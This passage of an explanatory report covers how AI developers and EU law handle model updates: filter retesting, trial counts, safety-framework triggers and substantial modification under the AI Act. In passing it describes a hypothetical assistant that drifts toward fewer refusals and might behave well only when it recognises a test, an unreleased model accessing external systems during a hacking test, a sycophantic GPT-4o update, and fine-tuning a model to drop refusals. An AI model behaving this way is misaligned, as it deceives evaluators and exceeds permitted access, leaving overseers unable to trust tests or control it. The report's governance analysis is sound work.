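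The paper describes the shift at 0.02 as tiny, about one degree of rotation. That figure is hard to reconcile with its formula for random noise, which adds a separate error to each of the embedding's 896 or 1,024 numbers. Together, those errors would be about 0.6 times as long as the embedding, enough to turn it by more than 30 degrees. If the experiment followed the formula, the classifiers still worked after a turn of about 17 degrees, which is much less alarming than failing at one degree.

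The noise was also artificial, and Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may shift embeddings differently. They report that filters work less well on models trained to follow instructions, but the one they tested had 4 billion parameters and the base model they compared it with had 0.6 billion, so the difference in size could also explain the gap.

The experiment therefore doesn't establish how often real updates break filters, but its recommendation is still sound. A developer should tie each filter of this kind to one version of the model, and retrain and test it with newly labelled examples whenever the model changes. Filters that read only text don't have this weakness, but they also need retesting on the new model's answers.

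### How many trials a retest needs

Once the board has chosen the tests, it has to decide how large they should be. The formula for sampling servers works here too, with harmful requests in place of servers. If Heron's new version handles all $n$ requests properly, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no failures in 300 trials, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. Even then, a service that gets a million such requests a day could fail on up to 1,000 of them.

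One failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, and the developer would need 473 trials with only one failure to bring it back to 1%. The developer should fix the number of trials in advance, because otherwise it could keep testing until the result looked good.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 300 requests are 30 questions, each phrased in ten ways, and the model always treats the ten versions alike. The test then contains only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit is about 9.5%. The limit applies only to the kind of request in the test, so it is weak evidence of how the model would respond to attackers who try something new.

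Retesting each small change separately can miss a slow decline. Suppose ten updates each lower Heron's refusal rate by one percentage point, from 80% to 70%. Comparing 100 answers from each of two consecutive versions would rarely reveal a one-point drop, but comparing about 300 answers from the latest version with 300 from the original would probably reveal the full ten-point drop (see the comparison of refusal rates between services). The developer should therefore compare each release with the last fully tested baseline as well as with the previous version.

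### When developers promise to test again

The first safety frameworks set numerical triggers for new evaluations. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 required them every three months and after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in algorithms. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 used a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's of May 2024 aimed for evaluations after every sixfold increase or three months of progress in fine-tuning.

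These rules were easy to check but sometimes awkward to follow. Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days late and concluded that the interval between evaluations encouraged rushed work, so in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. Compute also became a less reliable indicator of a model's abilities. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it noted that advances in reasoning could produce new abilities with less training.

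Current triggers mostly depend on a judgement about the model's capabilities. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, 2026, requires a published risk analysis when the company releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. If Anthropic determines that a model it uses only internally could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, such as sabotage, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination. The policy still has a calendar rule, but it now governs publication, requiring a broader report on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months.

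Anthropic's policy also covers changes to safeguards. If a risk report describes a safeguard, the company must either keep its practice in line with the description or track and report noteworthy changes. It should also make a strong effort to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. This rule is close to change control, but the company can report a change months after making it.

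OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for measuring dangerous capabilities "during each covered deployment". Covered deployments include every frontier model the company plans to release, and incremental updates with unexpectedly large capability gains. They also include major changes in how people can use an existing model, such as releasing its weights, if those changes make the earlier reports inapplicable.

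On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). An unreleased model had accessed external systems during an internal hacking test. The company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI still used the existing framework to classify Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for hacking.

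OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. Before deployment, OpenAI runs tests that take relatively few resources and indicate whether a model may have reached a new tier of risk. It also records why the remaining risk is acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". These conditions could work very well as retest triggers if they are specific. For example, one might state that the decision to release no longer holds if anyone raises the threshold of the biology filter.

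Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model, and another if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

All three companies' triggers have the same practical difficulty. A developer can't know that an update is significantly more capable, or unexpectedly so, until it has run some tests. It therefore needs to run a quick set of tests on every new checkpoint and agree in advance which results would prompt the full set.

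The triggers are also mainly about dangerous capabilities. The sycophantic GPT-4o was hardly more capable than its predecessor, so a test for increased capability would probably have missed it. Such a test would probably also miss a system prompt edit that makes the model less honest. Developers may well have internal rules for these changes, but the thresholds in their safety frameworks aren't designed to catch them.

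### Approving changes in advance

A board can't meet for every edit to a system prompt. Medical regulators have a partial solution, which they developed because makers of AI devices wanted to improve their products without applying for permission each time.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to authorise many medical devices before they go on sale, and significant changes can require another application. Under a law passed in 2022, a manufacturer can include a *predetermined change control plan* in its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. The FDA's final guidance for AI devices, first issued in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts:

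- **A description of the modifications** states exactly what the manufacturer intends to change.
- **A modification protocol** sets out how it will collect data, retrain the software, test each new version and install it, with the standards that the version must meet.
- **An impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

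Suppose a program detects bleeding in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining with images from new types of scanner, provided that the program still detects at least 95% of bleeds in a test set not used in training. If a new version detects only 93%, the manufacturer can't install it under the plan. If the manufacturer wants the program to detect tumours as well, the manufacturer must submit a new application, because changes under a plan must keep the device within its intended use.

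Heron's developer could write a similar plan for system prompts. It might allow changes to wording and formatting but not to safety instructions. Software would test each new prompt on 3,000 harmful requests, reject the prompt if there were any failures, and otherwise release it to 1% of users first. The change record would list the prompt's hash and the test results. The board would approve the plan once and then review a sample of the changes each month. Whether a developer planned a change in advance also matters under EU law.

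The comparison with medicine is weaker in two respects. The FDA is independent of the manufacturer, whereas Heron's developer would approve its own plan. And a program that reads brain scans has a narrow purpose with a measurable success rate, while people use an assistant for almost anything. A plan can only include tests for problems its authors have thought of, so a plan written in early 2025 might well have let the sycophantic update through. Such plans are best for narrow, frequent changes that the developer can easily reverse.

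### Models that learn while they serve users

All these procedures require that someone can test each change before it takes effect. That isn't possible for a model that learns continually from its users, because its weights change during use. The memory features in current assistants leave the weights unchanged and store notes for the model to read, which the developer can delete if they are harmful. Nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful habit from a model's weights.

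The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the problem with an imaginary programming assistant called CodeBot, which passes its safety tests and then learns from its users. Some users are security researchers, so it gradually learns more about breaking into systems. When CodeBot refuses a request, users often reply that they have a legitimate reason, and most of them do. It learns that giving in usually pleases people, so it refuses less. After six months, the model has changed so much that the original test results no longer describe it, even though nobody attacked it or approved a change.

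Testing CodeBot all the time is only a partial answer, because it might also learn from the tests and come to behave well only when it recognises one. The developer could prevent this learning by running the tests on a separate copy whose weights can't change, but CodeBot might still behave differently when it recognised a test.

The Initiative proposes a *drift bound*, a limit on how far the model may move from its tested state before new tests are required. It is hard to decide what the bound should measure. In the two-weight example, neither weight of the second model changed by more than 1, but its answer changed by 100. A limit on changes to the weights could therefore miss a large change in behaviour. A limit on changes in the answers is safer but requires frequent testing with enough prompts to detect a small shift. The Initiative also suggests logging what the model learns and keeping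 the parts responsible for safe behaviour separate from the parts that learn, but says none of these ideas is fully developed.

The Initiative wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not yet reached frontier models. If it does, a developer could preserve some of the usual procedure by letting a private copy learn during the day, testing it overnight, and releasing it in the morning only if it passed. Each day's version would have a hash, a change record and its own test results. Users would wait a day to benefit from what the model had learned. Nightly testing would be much harder if each customer's model learned separately, because the developer would have thousands of new versions to test.

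## Substantial modification of high-risk AI systems in EU law

Heron's developer writes its own rules about which changes need new tests. If it sold a tool for sorting job applications in the EU, the law would partly determine those rules. The EU AI Act treats some changes to a product already on sale as *substantial modifications*, which require a new assessment of the product. Whether a change qualifies depends heavily on what the company wrote in its original assessment, the baseline for comparison.

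### Which products the test covers

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and AI models. *Article 3 Definitions* (springlex.netlify.app, 2024) defines an *AI system* as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A model is a component of a system. Heron 2's weights are a model, while the chatbot, with its prompt, filters and tools, is a system. The substantial modification test applies to systems, and general-purpose models have their own rules about when an update creates a new model.

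The test matters mainly for high-risk systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that already need an independent safety assessment, such as many medical devices. Others have an intended purpose listed under one of eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example. A general assistant like Heron 2 isn't high-risk by default.

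Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its *provider*, usually the company that developed it, must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy. A vendor of recruitment software can do this check itself. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the Act known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, biometrics is currently the only purpose on the list that can require an outside assessor.

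### The definition in Article 3(23)

A change is a substantial modification if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. It happens after the provider has put the system on the market or into service.
2. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
3. It either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

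The definition uses the word "affected", which can include improvements. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives examples of changes that could affect compliance, including new functions and any change in behaviour that makes a system meet a requirement to a different degree. On that reading, an update that makes a ranking tool more accurate could count as a substantial modification. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, an explanatory note to the Act, is broader still. It covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. A recital helps courts interpret the law but can't create a duty by itself.

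If nearly any useful update can affect compliance, whether an update is routine or substantial must depend mostly on the second condition.

The test also covers changes outside the weights. Schnurr recommends that official guidance sort changes by where they occur: in the model, in the surrounding system (including its tools and system prompt), in safeguards such as filters, or in the organisation that uses it. Most of these would change the hashes in a manifest like Heron's, but organisational changes would not. If a retailer stops having a person review the applications its software rejects, every file stays the same, but the system may no longer meet the requirement for human oversight.

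### A new assessment and perhaps a new provider

EU law treats a substantially modified system as a new system, and Article 43(4) (European Commission, *Article 43*) requires a new conformity assessment for it even if only its current user will keep using it.

Under Article 25, a customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk, and takes on the provider's duties, including the new assessment. The same applies to a company that gives an ordinary AI system a high-risk purpose. For example, a business that used Heron 2 to build a tool for filtering job applicants would become the provider of that tool, even if it never changed the weights.

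The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, this help includes, where relevant, enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. Refusing to help can now lead to a fine. The duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, so Heron's developer could avoid it by stating this in its terms.

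That sentence may not be enough. The Act separately requires suppliers of parts for a high-risk system to agree in writing with its provider on the information and access they will give. Schnurr points out that this rule has no matching exemption, so it's unclear whether a supplier that forbids high-risk uses still has to cooperate. Schnurr also finds no direct duty on a customer to tell the original provider about a modification. A vendor might therefore not learn that a customer had become a provider until it received a request for documents.

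### Learning systems and changes planned in advance

The Act has an express exception for systems that keep learning after they go on sale. A change in such a system, or in its performance, is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the initial assessment, and included it in the technical documentation. The FDA's change plans for medical devices are based on the same idea.

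Schnurr reads this exception as covering only changes that stay within the limits of the risk assessment. The provider can't qualify merely by stating that the system will learn. If CodeBot, the imaginary programming assistant that gradually stopped refusing requests, were a high-risk system, the exception wouldn't cover its drift unless the provider had anticipated and assessed it.

### Where the test comes from

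The concept comes from EU product safety law. If a workshop fits a much stronger motor to an old saw and sells it, the original safety assessment may say little about the saw that the buyer gets. The European Commission's *Blue Guide*, a 2022 notice that explains the product rules, sets out when such a product counts as new. Later laws have adapted the idea, as the summary by Schnurr shows:

| Rule | What it covers | When a change counts |
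|---|---|---|
| *Blue Guide* (guidance) | Products under the EU's common safety rules | The original performance, purpose or type changes in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee; the hazard changes or the risk rises; and someone supplies the product or puts it into service |
| AI Act, Article 3(23) | AI systems | The initial assessment did not foresee the change, which affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose |
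| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 3(30) | Products with digital elements | The change affects compliance with the cybersecurity requirements or alters the assessed purpose |
| Medical-device guidance (2023) | Devices with certificates issued under earlier EU law | The change is "significant" according to a flowchart and worked examples |

The AI Act's test for substantial modification is stricter than the *Blue Guide*'s in one respect. An unforeseen change of purpose is enough by itself under Article 3(23), whereas the *Blue Guide* also requires that the hazard has changed or the risk has increased.

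As in defence, the *Blue Guide* also doesn't require the provider to repeat tests on aspects that the modification didn't affect. For AI, it is difficult to show that an aspect was unaffected, since a change to one part of a model can alter its behaviour elsewhere. The *Blue Guide* allows software updates to count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance.

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, has the definition of substantial modification closest to the AI Act's. Under draft guidance, companies would consider whether an update opens a new way to attack the product, or changes the likelihood or impact of a risk they had already identified. A patch that only closes a security hole would usually not count as a substantial modification, but a new remote-access feature might. The final guidance, published on July 27, 2026, is not binding. According to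 the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, it includes 67 practical examples and covers substantial modification. The guidance's method should carry over to AI better than its thresholds, because the AI Act covers more than cybersecurity.

The medical-device guidance is a less direct comparison because it helps manufacturers decide whether an older device can stay on sale under its old certificate, whereas Article 3(23) concerns whether an assessed system needs a new assessment. Its flowchart and its examples of software changes that are and are not allowed under the old certificate are still a useful format for the AI guidelines.

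### A recruitment tool and its changes

Schnurr applies the test to a retailer that buys software to screen job applications. The vendor assessed it for ranking candidates for entry-level retail jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that judges candidates from video recordings. These changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment didn't anticipate them. The retailer would then become the provider and have to assess the new version.

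Smaller changes are harder to classify, and Schnurr does not settle how to classify them. Suppose the retailer keeps the original software but uses it for every job it advertises. Moving from one listed purpose to another is presumably a substantial modification, but here both the old and new uses are recruitment. A literal reading still favours a new assessment, because the vendor assessed the software for entry-level jobs, and ranking candidates for senior management is a different task.

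**Routine retraining.** The HR department regularly retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications. The new data are similar to the old, but the results may shift between demographic groups. Suppose the vendor's assessment allows yearly retraining if the shortlisting rates for men and women stay within three percentage points on a fixed set of equally qualified applications. The original model shortlists 20% of the men and 19% of the women, and the retrained one 21% and 16%. The assessment doesn't cover the retrained version because the gap is now five points. If the assessment hadn't covered retraining at all, even a version with a two-point gap could arguably be a substantial modification.

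**Changed scoring weights.** The department uses the vendor's controls to give some qualities more weight in the ranking and to lower the score needed for the shortlist. The code and training data stay the same, but the risk may change. The vendor clearly expected customers to use the controls, so whether this is a substantial modification depends on which settings it assessed. If it tested weights of up to 40% for unbroken work experience and the retailer sets 80%, the tool may start to exclude people who took time off to raise children. The vendor could prevent this by making the software reject settings outside the tested range.

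**A new underlying model.** The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the software with a newer version, and accuracy changes significantly. The vendor is already the provider, so the only question is whether the system needs a new assessment. The exception for learning systems probably doesn't apply, because the recital describes systems that adapt automatically, whereas the vendor made this change itself. The vendor would have to show that it planned for the swap. Although it can't describe a model that doesn't exist yet, it can list the tests any replacement must pass.

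The vendor may not know about the swap if its supplier serves successive releases under one name, as DeepSeek did. Their written agreement could require the supplier to give notice of updates or provide access to a fixed version. The 2026 amendment added AI models to the list of supplies that such agreements must cover.

Changing one AI system can affect another that nobody has modified. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery and another to monitor patients afterwards. The monitoring system sets its alarm threshold partly from the surgical risk score. The vendor of the risk system then recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, making it more accurate for elderly patients. A patient whose score falls may now get a looser alarm threshold, although nobody tested the alarm with the new scores. Taken separately, neither system has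 had a substantial modification, and the Act doesn't make clear who should check the combination.

General assistants have no initial conformity assessment to serve as a baseline. If HR staff use one to summarise CVs but still rank the candidates themselves, it's uncertain whether their employer has given it a high-risk purpose. It's even harder to tell when an agent starts comparing candidates as part of a larger task, because Article 25 applies when someone changes the intended purpose, and nobody may have decided to change it.

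It is also unclear how the Act applies to gradual releases. The Act exempts testing before a product goes on sale, but not testing in real-world conditions. High-risk systems have a separate procedure for real-world testing, which involves a test plan, registration and consent. If the vendor gives 1% of customers a new version of its recruitment tool, it may be testing that version or may already have deployed a modified system.

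### How broad the first assessment should be

The vendor could avoid much of this trouble by assessing more at the start. It could test the software on applications for all kinds of jobs, set limits for retraining, cover the full range of scoring weights, and list the tests for a new model. The smaller changes to the recruitment tool would then need no new assessment if they stayed within those limits. A vendor that assessed only one kind of job, one set of weights and one dated model might need a new assessment for each change. Its customers would also be at greater risk of becoming providers by accident.

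Schnurr argues for keeping routine updates outside the test for substantial modification. Companies build and maintain AI products through frequent updates, and they could put off improvements if each update might require new compliance work. There is also a practical case for a broad first assessment, since the vendor usually understands the software better than a retailer does and can test it once for all its customers.

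The main danger is that a vendor will claim more than it has tested. Recruitment vendors assess their own products, so no outsider has to approve the breadth of the assessment before the product goes on sale. Small updates could also add up to a large change even if each stays within the limits. Schnurr acknowledges this problem and suggests that regulators consider periodically checking whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, and weigh the benefit against the extra work. The same reasoning applies to comparing each release of Heron with the last fully tested baseline.

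Schnurr's paper belongs to a series by the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include companies and regulators. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave the series support or input, though according to the paper they bear no responsibility for its contents. Their involvement is relevant because companies that sell AI products benefit from a lenient test, although the periodic check would add to those companies' work.

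A broad assessment seems acceptable if the evidence is equally broad and the limits are specific enough for someone else to check. An auditor can compare the record with a limit such as "Any new model must pass these tests, with these minimum scores", whereas "The model may be updated" would cover almost anything.

### Dates and guidelines

The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, published in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, postponed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems with a listed purpose, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. The amendment did not change the definition of substantial modification or the rule that such a modification requires a new assessment.

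The Commission appears not to have issued its guidelines on substantial modification by early December 2026. In May it published draft guidelines on high-risk systems, more than three months late, but these help companies decide whether a system is high-risk, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026). More guidelines were to follow, Agence Europe reports in *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Omnibus sets a deadline of August 1, 2027 for advice on combining the Act with other product laws, but none for advice on substantial modification. It says only that support for companies should be ready "in due time".

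Systems already on sale when the requirements start to apply stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A vendor that launches a recruitment tool for private employers in November 2027 could therefore sell it indefinitely without a conformity assessment, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The amendment doesn't define a significant change in design, and a new underlying model might well be one. To rely on this exemption, the vendor would need to show what its tool consisted of on December 2, 2027, including the exact model version, prompts and filters.

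## When an updated general-purpose model counts as new in law

A recruitment tool often runs on another company's *general-purpose AI model*, which the EU AI Act defines as a model that can perform a wide range of tasks and is suited to many different systems. Article 3(23) doesn't cover changes to such models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain when the Commission treats a changed model as a new one. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

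The guidelines measure training in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Above $10^{25}$ operations, the Act presumes that the model carries *systemic risk*, meaning the large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

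### One pre-training run, one model

The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin when its large pre-training run starts. This is the main run that builds the model's general capabilities. Any later work on the model by the same developer, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, whether it happens before or after the model goes on the market.

Suppose Heron's developer uses $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations to pre-train a model and then makes three products from it:

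- In March it adds a little post-training and sells the result as Heron 2.
- In June it rounds the weights to 4 bits and sells a cheaper version.
- In October it adds $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations of reinforcement learning and sells the result as Heron 3, which is much better at hacking.

EU law treats all three as one model, although Heron 3 has had more training after the pre-training run than during it. If the developer started another large pre-training run, the result would be a new model, even if it behaved almost exactly like the old one.

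The European Commission says in its FAQ that it chose this rule, which applies "for now", for legal certainty, because nobody has yet found a good boundary between relevant and irrelevant changes. It also accepts that a release with a new name may not be a new model, and that deciding whether it is may require unpublished details about training. An outsider therefore can't tell from the name whether Heron 3 is new.

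According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, the final version made explicit that a developer's own later work never creates a new model. The rule is less clear for *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another. The Commission cites it as one reason it is hard to say where a model begins and ends. The imitating model is presumably separate if it had its own large pre-training run.

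The rule also affects deadlines. A developer that put a model on the EU market before August 2, 2025 has until August 2, 2027 to meet the Act's requirements for it. If Heron's pre-training run had produced a product that went on sale in June 2025, Heron 3 could have the same 2027 deadline, despite coming out in October 2026.

The Commission appears not to have revised the guidelines by early December 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two dates in 2026 for guidelines on general-purpose models but describes the July 2025 criterion.

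### When another company changes the model

The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version. The European Commission asks whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It uses training compute as an indicator, so the company generally becomes a provider if its modification takes more than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

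A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by six. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, so the threshold is a third of that, or $2.1 \times 10^{24}$. Fine-tuning that model on 10 billion tokens takes $4.2 \times 10^{21}$ operations, less than a tenth of 1% of the original training compute. A company would need to fine-tune it on about 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

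Developers often keep their training compute secret. If the modifier doesn't know the original model's figure and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

| Original training compute | Threshold | Modifier's compute | Does the modifier become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
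| $6.3 \times 10^{24}$, known | $2.1 \times 10^{24}$ | $4.2 \times 10^{21}$ | No |
| $6.3 \times 10^{24}$, known | $2.1 \times 10^{24}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ | Yes |
| $6.3 \times 10^{24}$, unknown to the modifier | $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ | $5 \times 10^{22}$ | Yes |
| $6 \times 10^{25}$, known | $2 \times 10^{25}$ | $5 \times 10^{24}$ | No |
| $6 \times 10^{25}$, unknown to the modifier | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | $5 \times 10^{24}$ | Yes, with the duties for systemic risk |

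A modifier that spends $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations on the largest model in the table uses only about 8% as much compute as the original developer, but it still becomes a provider if it doesn't know the original developer's figure. For the smaller model, the real threshold is about 63 times the fallback. Modifiers therefore have good reason to ask for the original developer's figure or estimate it, and the Commission accepts estimates with a margin of error of 30%.

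If the model has no systemic risk, a modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the safety duties.

If a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, the developer may keep control of the weights. The Commission considers that this control may be important in deciding which of them modified the model. If the developer did, the result is still the same model.

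The threshold can miss dangerous changes that take little compute. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* makes this objection, and notes that the number is only an indicator of a significant change. Suppose someone trains the 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens to stop it refusing harmful requests. The training takes one 500,000th of the threshold, but could raise the risk far more than 5 trillion tokens of ordinary text would. Under the general test, that person might still become a provider, but in practice most companies will probably check only the number.

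The Commission admits that few modifications now reach the threshold, and expects more to do so as companies spend more compute on them.

### Why an auditor can't rely on the legal model

Heron 2, its 4-bit version and Heron 3 have different weight hashes and abilities. A statement that "the model" has passed its risk assessment could be legally correct even though an auditor could not tell from it which of the three was tested. The two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested in spring 2026 were presumably also one model in law, but only the later one completed the Cooling Tower attack.

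One served system can also contain several legal models. Heron's router sends overflow traffic to a smaller model, which may come from a different pre-training run. Loosening an output filter changes the manifest but not the legal model. An auditor can record the legal model as one line in the manifest, but has to identify the tested and deployed configurations by their hashes.

The Commission could fairly reply that it never meant the rule to identify versions, and that treating versions as one model doesn't let the developer neglect any of them. The developer must keep its technical documentation current throughout the model's lifecycle. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must also assess that risk continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. If each round of post-training created a new model, developers would produce many nearly identical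 documents and argue about which changes were too small to count as a new model.

This is a good defence of the rule as a way of assigning duties, but the rule's usefulness to an auditor depends on what the documentation contains. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* to show that they comply with the Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that under Measure 1.1, in the transparency chapter, a developer that signs the code must complete a documentation form before putting a model on the market and then keep it up to date. Measure 1.1 also requires the developer to keep superseded versions of the form for ten years after the model goes on the market.

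The form has a field for evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a secure hash if the developer distributes the files, or a web address if it offers the model as a service. The hash would be useful to an auditor, but the web address wouldn't, because the developer can serve a different version from the same address.

### What the Code of Practice requires after an update

The code's Safety and Security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Under Measure 1.2, a developer that signs the chapter runs relatively light tests throughout the model's lifecycle, at trigger points it chooses. These might depend on time, training compute or the number of people with access. The developer must carry out a full risk assessment before the model first goes on the market, and again when an update meets the conditions in Measure 7.6.

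Those conditions concern the *Model Report*, a document in which the developer explains to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, why the model's remaining risks are acceptable. Measure 7.2 also requires the developer to list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The measure gives five examples of such grounds:

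- One of the conditions that the developer listed has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially, for example through more post-training, new tools or more computation for each answer.
- People are using the model, or building it into products, in a materially different way.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
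- New evidence or better test methods indicate that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before the changed model reaches the market. This is the code's closest equivalent to a Class I change. Heron 3 would clearly need a new assessment and an updated report, even though it isn't a new model in law. Giving Heron 2 permission to send emails might require both too.

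For its most capable models, the developer must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting haven't changed, or if it will release a more capable model in less than a month. Each update includes a changelog, a version number and a date.

The word "materially" causes difficulty because the developer judges its own change. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update of April 2025 to be subtle, so it might well have concluded that the rule didn't apply. The lighter tests under Measure 1.2 are meant to catch such mistakes, but they can do so only if they cover the behaviour that changed.

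Appendix 2 reduces the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, usually one that has already been through the full process. To qualify as such for a particular risk, the newer model must score no higher than the reference on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm, and know of no difference in its design, tendencies or safeguards that could raise the risk. The developer can then skip some of the outside evaluation and the six-monthly report.

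The 4-bit version of Heron 2 would probably qualify, since compression tends to lower scores slightly. But an ability benchmark wouldn't show whether compression had also made the model refuse less often, and the condition about known differences helps only if somebody has looked for such differences.

**Whether the tested version must match the deployed one.** The chapter doesn't expressly require a developer to test the exact version that users get. It has three rules that come close:

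- Under Appendix 3.2, tests must match the expected use of the model, including equivalent tools and scaffolding. The European Commission cites this as one of the parts of the code that apply to AI agents.
- Under Measure 7.1, the Model Report must describe the versions on the market and how their risks and safeguards differ.
- Under Measure 3.5, outside evaluators must get free access, after release, to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards.

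A developer that tested a near-final checkpoint could probably satisfy all three if it described the versions accurately. The AI Office would then have grounds to ask what changed between the test and the release. But without hashes, it would have to rely on the developer to identify which version was tested and which was released.

### Arena tests, previews and A/B tests

Many of the Act's duties start when a developer places a model on the market. This means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU, as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission's guidelines list nine examples, including access through a programming interface, a chatbot on a website, and a copy on a customer's own computers. None of them is a test version, and the Commission's later FAQ doesn't cover test versions either. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines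 Insights* (2025) says the guidelines alone don't settle what placing on the market means.

Under the lifecycle rule, a trial of Heron 3 doesn't place a new model on the market if Heron 2 is already on sale, because a model can be placed on the market for the first time only once. Whether a trial counts as placing a model on the market still matters for the first version from a new pre-training run.

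**Arena tests.** The developer might enter that first version, under a code name, on a public voting site like LMArena. This looks like placing it on the market, because Europeans can use it free of charge and the developer hopes to gain commercially from the ranking. The developer could reply that the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. That argument is weaker when thousands of strangers are using the model for their own purposes, and the Act's exemption for testing doesn't cover real-world tests. Neither the Commission nor a court appears to have ruled on the question.

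Supplying a model to selected customers probably counts, even if it is called a preview, because the Commission sets no minimum number of users and its examples include supplying a single customer. Giving the model to a testing laboratory is different, because the laboratory receives it for evaluation, not commercial use.

In an A/B test, a company gives some users a new version and compares their results with everyone else's. If 1% of European users get a model from a new pre-training run through the ordinary chatbot, the developer has supplied it for use, so the duties probably begin that day rather than at the public launch. If the version comes from the old run, there is no new model, but before the test begins, a developer that has signed the code would still have to complete any Model Report update that Measure 7.6 requires.

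A model used only inside the company may still fall under the Act. The Commission counts internal use as placing on the market if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. For example, a developer might use an unreleased model to screen every request to its public chatbot. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that in-house models are outside the rules. The Act does exempt models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research.

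A cautious developer could treat the model as placed on the market when any member of the European public first uses it, and have its manifest and Model Report ready by then. The developer could also block European users from the test.

### What the AI Office can now demand

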